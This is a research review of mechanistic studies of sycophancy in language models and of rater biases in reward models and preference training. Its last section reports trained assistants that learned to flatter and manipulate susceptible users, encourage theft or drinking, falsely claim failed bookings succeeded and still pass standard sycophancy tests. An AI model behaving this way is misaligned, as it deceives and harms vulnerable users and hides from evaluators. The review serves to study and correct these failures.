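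In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to follow a user's opinion through the network, because comparing finished replies can't show how the opinion gets into them. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the user suggests a wrong option. For about a third of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably got right, at least one wrong suggestion changed its answer.

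For each question they ran the model three times.

| Run | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question and four options | D, helium (correct) |
| Deceptive | The same, with "I believe the answer is (B)" | B, hydrogen (wrong) |
| Label-swapped | No opinion, but helium and hydrogen exchange letters | B, helium (correct) |

The label-swapped run is a useful control because the answer changes from D to B in both altered runs, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. A part of the network that matters in both runs probably helps retrieve answers in general, while a part that matters only in the deceptive run is related to the opinion.

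The researchers then copied the final token's activation from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time. They measured how far ahead D was of B:

recovery = (lead after patching − lead in altered run) / (lead in plain run − lead in altered run)

For example, if D leads by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 in the deceptive run, a patch that puts D ahead by 1 restores 3 of the 6 lost points, a recovery of 0.5. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect until layer 17, where recovery rose sharply. In the deceptive run, recovery began to rise around layer 12. So information about the opinion reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

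Other studies of Llama models had already found the later step. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the model's preferences with and without the user's opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19. They used the logit lens, which reads each layer's activation as if it came from the network's last layer. The logit lens doesn't detect the opinion's earlier arrival, because at that stage the opinion isn't yet in the form of an answer.

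Chen and colleagues next patched individual attention heads. One group of late heads, which they called answer-retrieval heads, mattered in both altered runs. Another group, which they called opinion heads, mattered only in the deceptive run and was mostly several layers earlier. Probes on the opinion heads could detect the user's wrong answer but not the correct one. Probes on the answer-retrieval heads detected whichever answer the model was about to give.

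Patching four opinion heads cut the share of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. Ablating a single head, which sets its output to zero, raised accuracy in the deceptive run by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

These heads do more than copy a letter. The researchers compared the ten most important early heads in the original format with the top ten in each of three others: open-ended trivia, a second turn in which the user corrects the model, and an opinion that only describes the answer. In the last format, the user believes the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming hydrogen. Eight of the ten heads were the same in each comparison.

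The opinion heads also seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. When the researchers moved an answer-retrieval head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. Such a pointer resembles the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about beliefs, which only make sense within their own story.

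The model therefore keeps the suggested answer separate from the process that retrieves its own answer, and one can largely remove the suggestion without disabling that process. This is separability in the demanding sense, but it has been only partly tested, because nobody checked whether the model could still report the user's belief after the opinion heads were ablated. A useful assistant would stop repeating the man's view of the supplement but still represent that he trusts it, perhaps through something like the belief selector that Steele and colleagues found.

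"Opinion" may also be too specific a name for these heads. When Chen and colleagues compared Llama with its version before instruction tuning, they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)". Early heads with the same role still appeared, and seven of the top ten were common to both versions. These heads might carry any answer the prompt puts forward, regardless of who believes it. Giving the user and a third person different opinions would test this.

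In the same comparison, instruction tuning left the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged but raised the average effect of the ten strongest early heads from 0.051 to 0.116. The tuning seems to have amplified a mechanism that the model had already learned from predicting text.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also apply pressure without suggesting an answer. When Chen and colleagues had the user reply only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Some of the other heads reduced sycophancy when the user named an answer but increased it when the user only expressed doubt.

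Several of these pushback heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user's challenge. Restoring the heads' output from before the challenge also helped that answer recover. Encoding an answer doesn't by itself mean suppressing it, but together the two findings suggest that the heads suppress the original answer, which allows another to replace it. This evidence comes from fewer models because Gemma gave in on only 12 usable questions, too few to analyse.

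In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of challenge in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes to distinguish conversations where the model abandons a correct answer from those where it keeps the answer. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was right 99.6% of the time, but steering along its direction hardly helped. Steering a small set of attention heads worked better, reducing the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

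The probes may have detected apologies as well as changed answers, because models that gave in usually also apologised. In one example, Gemma correctly said that Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus, then took it back when challenged. With steering, it kept the right answer but still began its reply with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" So steering can change the answer without removing the deferential tone. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar separation between agreement and praise.

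Ablating opinion heads could stop an assistant from adopting the insomniac's view of the supplement, but it might still back down when he writes "Really?", because that pressure works through a different mechanism. A developer who measured only one kind of pressure could think the problem was solved.

### Whether the model still registers the error

When an assistant agrees with a user who is wrong, it may have stopped representing the truth, or it may still represent the truth but say something else. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues for the second possibility, based on tests of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they respond to true and false statements, then by how differently they respond to a user whose opinion is right and one whose opinion is wrong. The two rankings shared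 between 40% and 87% of their top heads, depending on the model, with a median of 67%.

In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% before, 70% after). These heads seem to help keep the model from agreeing with false claims.

The shared heads don't play that role in every model. Zeroing them in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points. Pandey notes that the model's factual accuracy was unaffected, but it was 50% both before and after, the same as guessing. When Pandey ranked heads by patching instead of by the size of their response, the top 15 for the two tasks shared ten heads in Gemma-2-2B but only three in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap is stronger evidence that models register false claims than it is for one shared mechanism.

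The results for Qwen3-8B do give some support to the title's claim. Although the model agreed with every false opinion in the test, its activations still distinguished true claims from false ones. A probe trained on its responses to right and wrong opinions could also recognise false statements, with an AUROC of at least 0.83.

Training can also reduce sycophancy without removing this signal. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B reduced sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey trained Mistral-7B to resist false claims, which lowered its sycophancy from 28% to 2%. Probes transferred between the two tasks about as well as they did before this training.

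Genadi and colleagues found a weaker relationship between sycophancy and truth than Pandey did. Their sycophancy directions had an average cosine of only −0.22 with truthfulness directions, while Pandey reports cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and lying. The opposite signs are probably consistent, since a direction that points away from truth points towards falsehood. The sizes differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, whether or not the model gave in, which is close to *t* in the calculation above. Genadi and colleagues compared giving in with standing firm after the model had answered correctly, which is closer to *a*.

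*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that some truth directions work across many domains while others are specific to one. The specific directions were better for steering. The paper also finds that later training moves a model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of falsehood, so a general lie detector might miss sycophantic lies.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) disagree most sharply with Pandey in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They added a hint to medical exam questions, saying that someone with a given qualification thinks a wrong answer is right. They trained probes to read the correct answer from activations on questions without a hint, then applied them to activations on questions with one. When a hint citing a physician changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about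 5% after a late layer. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge.

An accuracy of 5% is too low to support that conclusion. With four options, a probe that finds nothing should be right about 25% of the time. This probe was reliably wrong, apparently because it was detecting the hinted answer. At that layer, the final token holds the answer the model is about to give, as Chen and colleagues found with their answer-retrieval heads, so the probe had probably learned to read the model's output. The correct answer could still be represented at another token, or along a direction that training a probe without hints would never have required it to use.

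One of the paper's examples suggests that Gemma still knew the relevant physiology when a hint led it to the wrong answer. Asked about a diabetic patient, it worked out the right changes in the urine both with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that contradicted its own reasoning.

Persuasive text seems to work in a similar way. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a passage arguing for a wrong option before a question and traced its effect in four families of models. A few heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to, and the passage shifts their attention to the wrong one. In a Llama 3 model, the most important head was again at layer 17. Restoring only this head's original attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points on average, close to the 47 points from restoring its whole output.

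Probes could still distinguish the correct option from the promoted one at the tokens where the options appear. Sun and colleagues used this to train a small correction to the heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points. But the promoted option was always false, so the probes and the correction may have learned to recognise whichever option the passage promotes. Tests with passages that argue for the correct option would show whether the model represents which option is correct.

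This experiment measures the model's own persuadability and leaves open whether the model represents how easily its user is persuaded.

### Whose opinion it is

Responding to a person's expertise isn't necessarily a bias, since a physician's view of a medical question is better evidence than a first-year student's. Joswin and colleagues found that a student's hint had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, while a physician's lowered it from roughly 60% to 15%. However, Wang and colleagues found that the same model and six others agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and that describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

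The order of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put the hint after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) finds that moving an authority's claim from the beginning to the end raises sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. This effect seems too small to explain the whole difference. The two groups' experiments also differed in subject matter and in whether the expert was the user or someone else.

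Wang and colleagues go further and say that models don't represent the user's expertise at all. They base this on the average activations for beginners, intermediates and experts, which were very similar in one late layer, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.997. But a difference can still be decodable from the activations when the averages are similar, as was true of Holmov and colleagues' user vectors. A probe for expertise would have been a better test.

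Joswin and colleagues didn't find a general direction for trusting experts either. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding this difference back to the same question changed between 63% and 82% of answers to the suggested one, but adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7%. The signal seems to be tied to a particular answer, which fits the finding that opinion heads carry a pointer into the prompt. So subtracting an average "physician" direction isn't enough to make an assistant less deferential to physicians.

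### Questions without a correct answer

All the experiments so far separate, to some extent, a user's stated opinion from the answer the model would otherwise give. They can't separate what a user wants from the user's mistakes, because they don't vary what the user wants. Someone who says that the answer is hydrogen presumably wants the right answer in every run.

Questions about opinions are closer to questions about values. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared conversations where the user objects after the assistant corrects a false claim with ones where the user objects after the assistant stays neutral on the user's strong opinion. The researchers found separate directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions.

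In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for sycophancy on facts and on opinions had a cosine of 0.84, and a probe trained on facts did almost as well on opinions as one trained on opinions (AUROC 0.91 vs. 0.93). In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11, and the probe trained on facts did much worse on opinions than the one trained on opinions (0.61 vs. 0.92). Whether the two kinds of sycophancy are separable therefore depends on the model. Steering Llama with two directions instead of one lowered its sycophancy from 11% to 9% on facts and from 14% to 7% on opinions. Tuning two strengths instead of one would help somewhat anyway, so this is modest evidence that the distinction is useful.

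Pandey found a different pattern with contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." Many of the same heads were important for both facts and opinions, but the directions for the two were nearly perpendicular in every model tested. The choice of contrasts may explain this. For facts, Pandey compared users who were wrong with users who were right. For opinions, where nobody is right, Pandey compared agreeing with disagreeing. The directions would probably differ even in a model that treated facts and opinions alike. Baez and colleagues compared giving in with standing firm in both cases, so their cosines are easier to interpret.

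Even so, a person's opinions can differ from what they want. The man with insomnia may believe that adults should stay up as late as they like, and still want to be asleep by eleven. If he objects to a neutral answer and the assistant then endorses his opinion, the endorsement could support something he values or help him rationalise a habit he regrets. Baez and colleagues would label both cases as sycophantic, because they base their labels only on what the model did.

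To test whether the opinion heads also carry what the user wants, one could keep his claim about the supplement fixed and vary why he is asking. In one version, he wants to know whether it works before he spends more money. In another, he has already decided to take it and wants help keeping a regular bedtime. In both versions, ablating the heads should make the assistant less likely to say that the supplement works, but it should still give advice about money in the first and about bedtimes in the second. If the advice became the same, the heads would be carrying more than his opinion.

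## Reward models and the biases of the people who rate

An assistant may agree with the man about his supplement partly because earlier raters preferred answers that agreed with them. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and often use the choices to train a reward model, a network that scores how good an answer is. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, so it can learn to exploit any error in the scoring.

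Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

This is the earlier formula with the rationality level β set to 1. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose one answer confidently tells the man that the supplement will work, and another says it probably won't. If raters choose the confident answer three times out of four, its best-fit score is log 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other's.

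The 1.1 gap in scores combines everything that influenced the choice. For example, raters may value the accurate answer 0.4 more for its content but the confident one 1.5 more for its tone, which puts the confident answer 1.1 ahead. Random rating errors mostly make preferences look weaker than they are. If most raters share a bias toward confident answers, it raises the scores of those answers, and collecting more votes measures the bias more precisely without removing it.

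### What the votes can reveal

It helps to know who cast each vote, but only up to a point. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, assume that rater k acts on a distorted score:

perceived score = r(answer) + θₖ × δ(answer)

Here δ is 1 if the answer has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. The number θₖ is rater k's bias towards that attribute, which equals the average bias of all raters plus rater k's deviation from that average.

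Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, compare a long answer with a short one that is otherwise equally good. Ana gives length a weight of 0.5 and Ben gives it 0.1, so the average weight is 0.3 and theirs differ from it by 0.2 and −0.2. At least three explanations fit their votes.

| Explanation | Real value of length | Ana's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length is worthless | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
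| The average rater is right | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ben is right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

In every row, Ana chooses the long answer 62% of the time and Ben 52%. We can tell from the votes that Ana's bias is 0.4 higher than Ben's, but not how much of their shared preference for length is a mistake. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same is true for any number of raters, provided that shared comparisons of answers with and without the attribute link all the raters.

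A reward model can learn the shared 0.3 as if it were a value, because every long answer gets it regardless of who rates it. The model can't learn the deviations, because its input doesn't identify the rater, so they show up only as disagreement between raters. Even the deviations need not be biases, since Ana may simply want more detail than Ben does.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model. The change in the assistant's own probabilities serves as the score. The researchers ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names and names coded as black. Ordinary DPO raised the probability that a small Qwen model signed with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96. When they added a bias parameter to the training, it rose only to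 0.55. Across two models and both kinds of name, the parameter removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the votes alone didn't produce it. Training started from a model that used the names about equally often, with the bias parameters at zero, and attributed most of the shared preference to the raters. The researchers could instead have chosen a target rate for each kind of name. They call this choice a "normative decision", and the votes don't determine it. The decision is easy for signatures because they have nothing to do with how good an answer is.

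The method also estimated each rater's bias, and these estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values. Adding a constant to every estimate does not change a correlation, so these figures reflect only how well the method estimated the differences between raters, which votes can reveal. Its estimates of the raters' shared bias were less accurate. For names coded as black, the small model's estimate was between 0.62 and 0.68, while the true average was 1.13.

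Length is harder to judge than signatures because a longer answer is sometimes better. Training with DPO on votes from 227 real raters made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the bias parameter removed about half of that increase. The right amount to remove is unknown.

### Assumptions that make recovery possible

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove a more encouraging result. They assume that each answer reflects hidden variables, some bias-free and some spurious, and show that a learner can obtain a representation with all the information in the bias-free variables and none from the spurious ones. The representation may still mix the bias-free variables together, so it wouldn't necessarily separate one value from another.

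In one version of the theorem, the learner has a measurable stand-in for the bias, such as the answer's length. The bias-free variables are then defined as all those statistically independent of length. If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness therefore counts as spurious, however much people value it. The proof also requires that the text exactly determines the hidden variables, and that changing the length shifts the spurious variables enough to expose them.

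In the other version, nobody names the bias. This requires several assumptions about the raters:

- Each rater's score is a weighted sum of the hidden variables that the rater responds to.
- The hidden variables and the raters' weights vary in enough different ways, and the weights don't cancel out by coincidence.
- The distribution of a rater's scores determines the parameters behind it.
- Every rater responds to every bias-free variable.
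- No spurious variable influences every rater.

The last two assumptions allow the learner to treat whatever all raters respond to as bias-free. Ana and Ben both respond to length, so the method would keep length as a value. If Ben's weight on length were exactly zero, the method would discard length as spurious. The method would also discard a real value that only some raters hold, such as wanting an answer to cite its sources. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone responds to would be indistinguishable from a genuine one, which agrees with the theorem of Ferrara and colleagues.

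Their experiments cover only the case where the researcher names the bias. In one, they added "Yes, you are right" to answers in the training data so that the phrase usually appeared with the correct answer. When they weakened or reversed this pattern in testing, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, slightly worse than guessing, while their method's accuracy never fell below 63%. Removing a known cue can therefore help, but the experiments don't test whether disagreement between raters can reveal an unknown one.

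### Biases that the reward model adds

A reward model can also develop preferences that its raters don't have:

rater's choice = want + rater's error
model's choice = rater's choice + model's error

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the model's error for five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one feature. One rewrite turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The language model then rewrote each exaggerated answer to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

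Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for list formatting.

To find out where these preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, meaning that people slightly disfavored them overall, and 0.36 with a reward model's choices.

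The raters' slight preference for jargon seems to have become a strong one in the models. The raters may not have liked jargon itself, since knowledgeable writers' answers could be both better and more technical. A reward model trained only on the raters' choices can learn to reward the technical words instead of the quality. However, different people judged the rewritten pairs and the training pairs, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

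The strength of a rater's bias also doesn't determine how much training amplifies it. The 227 raters in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues favoured Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists, about as strongly as they favoured length, but DPO made the small model's answers a third longer and barely changed how often they used Markdown.

Using the human majority as the standard counts any bias that most people share as correct. The models' agreement with people on list formatting may mean that lists are useful, or that both overrate them. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on pairs in which the worse answer had an exaggerated feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models hadn't favoured these two features more than people did,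 so training against them overcorrected.

### Reading preference from activations

A network's activations might separate people's wants from their errors even though its score combines them. The simplest test is whether a probe can detect people's preferences at all. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested this on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model not trained as a reward model. A linear probe picked the reply that a person had preferred in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 52.9% for a rule based on the replies' lengths and the overall size of the activations. On a variant of the same model, the figures were 61.9% and 53.2%.

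The activations therefore contain some information about preference beyond length, but not much. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%. Kirin had earlier reported 95.2% for another classifier, but withdrew the figure after finding that this classifier favoured whichever reply came first, which in the original test was always the preferred one.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would be a human simulator, meaning that it would detect what raters liked, including the answers they liked by mistake. To get past this limit, researchers have tried to break the score into parts.

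Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a sum over the features of a sparse autoencoder:

score = sum of (strength of feature × weight of feature)

This makes it possible to see which features raised or lowered an answer's score, without making the model less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on a standard benchmark, compared with 71.8 for the best conventional model of about 8 billion parameters.

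The published examples include a positively weighted feature for calculations and programming and a negatively weighted one for harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, which raised the scores of safe answers to dangerous requests and left other scores almost unchanged. This is good evidence that researchers can adjust part of what the model rewards, but the study didn't try to separate raters' values from their biases. It classified features as positive or negative by whether they matched people's preferences, so a feature for a confident tone that raters mistakenly like would also count as positive.

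A feature's name can also hide a bias. GPT-4o labelled one positive feature "ethical considerations", but one of the feature's three examples is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. Another is a polite offer to discuss equality and respect instead. The feature might represent the tone of a courteous refusal rather than ethics. Testing it on answers that are ethical but blunt, and on answers that are polite but harmful, would help show which it represents.

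### Suppressing a bias inside the model

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for features that represent formatting. They used 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. For each feature in an existing sparse autoencoder, they calculated how much more active it was on the Markdown version and how consistent this difference was across pairs. They then set the ten highest-ranking features to zero while the reward model scored new answers.

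The table shows the average accuracy of six reward models. The last column is for a simpler method, which subtracts the difference in means between Markdown and plain text.

| Answer with the fancier style | Unedited | Ten features set to zero | Difference in means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

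Setting the features to zero made the models less likely to choose a wrong answer for its style, and lowered their accuracy by only a point when the styles matched. Most of the preference for style remained, with the gap between the top and bottom rows falling from about 42 points to 30.

Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the difference in means ruined the models' judgement. The comparison may be unfair to the simpler method, because they subtracted the difference at each chosen layer even though the residual stream is cumulative. If formatting adds (2, 0) at an early layer and later layers leave it unchanged, the measured difference is (2, 0) at every layer from then on. Subtracting it at ten of those layers would remove (20, 0) in total, which could push the activations far outside their normal range. Subtracting it at a single layer would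 be a fairer test.

The sparse features also mixed formatting with content. One was active on both Markdown headings and instructions for installing software. When the researchers suppressed the features they had found in one reward model in a second model, called Tulu, Tulu's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on pairs with matching styles. Formatting preferences couldn't have helped Tulu on those pairs, so it must have been using the same features to score content.

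In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, with one feature reserved for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They trained the length feature, for example, to follow differences in word count and to respond in the right direction when a rewrite made an answer longer or shorter. The best-matching features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder had an average correlation of 0.26 with the attributes. The extra training raised this to 0.55, which is still only moderate.

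To reduce an attribute's influence, the researchers changed the weights *w* with which the reward model turns its final activations into a score:

new weights = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

*C* is the direction in which activations vary together with the attribute's feature, and λ sets the strength of the edit. Since *C* comes from ordinary answers, it can include other things that go with the attribute. Suppose one activation number represents length, another represents thoroughness, and the reward model gives both a weight of 1. If thorough answers tend to be longer, *C* might be (2, 1). With λ at 1, the new weights are:

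(1, 1) − (3/5) × (2, 1) = (−0.2, 0.4)

The score no longer rises with length across the whole dataset, but the model now penalises length itself and gives thoroughness less than half its previous weight. Liu and colleagues limit such damage by choosing λ so that accuracy on held-out pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount.

The edits raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks, averaged over five reward models. The largest gain is the least informative because that benchmark contains only pairs where people rejected the longer answer. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%, so the benchmark can't detect a model that has started to undervalue length. Better evidence comes from two assistants that the researchers trained with an edited reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers less wordy and less sycophantic than those of assistants trained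 with the original, and about as good or slightly better overall.

Editing along the direction that represents an attribute also worked poorly. When Liu and colleagues used the features' own directions instead of *C*, the gains from a single edit fell from 6–16 points to about half a point. Editing along the direction of Gemma's sycophancy probe worked poorly too.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

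In these debiasing methods, researchers chose what to treat as a bias before looking inside the model. If Sun and colleagues had written pairs that differed in accuracy instead of formatting, they could have used the same procedure to look for accuracy features and set those to zero too. The activations don't show that formatting is a mistake and accuracy is a value. Researchers make this further normative assumption when they write the pairs.

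BIASREDUCER automates part of the choice by ranking its seven attributes for each new set of answers. The ranking depends on how strongly each attribute influences the scores, not on how wrong that influence is. On medical questions, hedging might influence the scores most because careful answers deserve credit. For example, the right answer to the man with insomnia, "It probably won't help," is hedged.

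The features in these studies also describe answers, not raters. A feature for confident wording represents only that an answer sounds confident. The reward model's preference for confidence lies in how the rest of the network uses that feature, which in SARM is a single weight. If the weight is 0.3, perhaps 0.1 reflects the real usefulness of a clear answer and 0.2 reflects the raters' bias toward a confident tone, but the model need not store the two amounts separately. A model can therefore have separate features for confidence and accuracy while the weight on each still combines what raters want with the errors they make.

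A reward model might still represent raters' errors somewhere else. Developers usually build it from a language model, and Horter and colleagues found that language models can recognise many biased judgements. A researcher could test this by simulating raters, as Ferrara and colleagues did. Some would reward a longer answer only when the extra text is informative, while others would also reward padding. The researcher would know which votes were mistakes and could train a probe to detect them, then test the probe on new topics and on a different kind of mistake. If it worked only for padding, it would be detecting a feature of the text rather than the raters' errors.

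For each declared attribute, only a little information is missing from the votes. In the example with Ana and Ben, it is a single number. If we trust Ben's judgement of length, the value of length is 0.1 and Ana's bias is 0.4. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a few judgements by people known to be unbiased, though somebody still has to decide who those people are.

Knowing which attributes to declare is harder. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two attributes of the names, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in the model. They also tested an existing correction for length at its published strength. It shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens, but 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. A rater's preference for testimonials could remain after all of these corrections if nobody looked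 for it.

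## Systems trained on approval, and who they learn to mislead

A reward model usually has no information about who will rate an answer, so an assistant trained on its scores can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. Companies can also train an assistant directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In that case, the person who asks the question also grades the answer, and the question contains clues about what they will approve of. If some users approve of any confident answer, training can make the assistant confident with them and careful with users who check.

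An assistant that treats persuadable people differently must compute something that distinguishes them from other people. That could be a representation of persuadability, or only a prediction of what will earn a thumbs-up.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the approval of simulated users in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and repeated the process.

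| Setting | The user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted to drink, gamble, steal or the like | To encourage the temptation |
| Booking | Wants tickets, but the booking tool fails | To say the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

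In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made most therapy users reward good advice instead. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest good advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, probably because the tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

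### How little the assistant needs to know

This training can succeed without a separate estimate of how persuadable someone is. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If the assistant gives a probability p that the user is susceptible, the expected ratings are:

encouragement = 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p
caution = 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p

Encouragement gets a higher expected reward whenever p is above 6/11, or about 55%. The assistant needs to know only p, which it can estimate from anything that predicts the rating.

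Williams and colleagues tested several cues, with half of the users susceptible.

| What distinguishes susceptible users | Result |
|---|---|
| Their message makes it fairly clear, with no background notes | The assistant learns to target them faster than with the "gullible" notes |
| Their message gives few clues | It struggles in one turn but succeeds in two |
| Nothing in the opening message | Its conversations are harmful for 75% of susceptible users and 20% of others |
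| Their favourite colour is red, while the others prefer blue | It learns faster than with the "gullible" notes |

When the openings were identical, an observer who guessed that a user was susceptible whenever the conversation was harmful would have been right 77.5% of the time. The assistant's replies must therefore have depended on the kind of user. But this dependence may have come from a simple rule, such as encouraging everyone a little and stopping if the user objects.

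The model also needs stronger evidence when fewer users are susceptible. With the ratings above and half of users susceptible, encouragement earns a higher average rating once susceptible users are more than 1.2 times as likely as other users to give a cue. If only 2% are susceptible, they have to be about 59 times as likely to give it. An explicit note about gullibility could easily be that informative, but a slightly needy tone probably couldn't.

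The colour experiment is the clearest warning for interpretability. A probe trained to pick out susceptible users in that assistant could work perfectly by detecting "red". Steering along its direction might turn the harmful advice on and off, so a researcher who didn't know about the colours could easily name the direction "gullible".

The researchers suspect that learning was slower with the original notes because the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first. If so, the model already represented something about gullibility before this training, and that representation initially helped protect people.

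To study how the assistant justified its behaviour, Williams and colleagues varied only a user's character traits and had the assistant write out its reasoning before each reply. It almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, though it often also expressed a willingness to manipulate them. As in the case of the users Claude recognised, written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model represents someone.

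### Stated weakness and a needy tone

Later work confirmed that this targeting can arise but found that it depends on the model and the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 older models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of these settings. Half of the users in each were susceptible. They measured how much more harmful the models' replies were for susceptible users than for others.

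Larger models showed less of this targeting in the therapy setting, where notes stated the user's weakness (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). They showed more in the advice setting, where the assistant had to infer the weakness from how much the message sought validation (+0.81). The correlation was also positive for politics (+0.72).

To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the assistant it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation with size. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after they also added notes about the user's weakness and removed the difference in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to stated vulnerability, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

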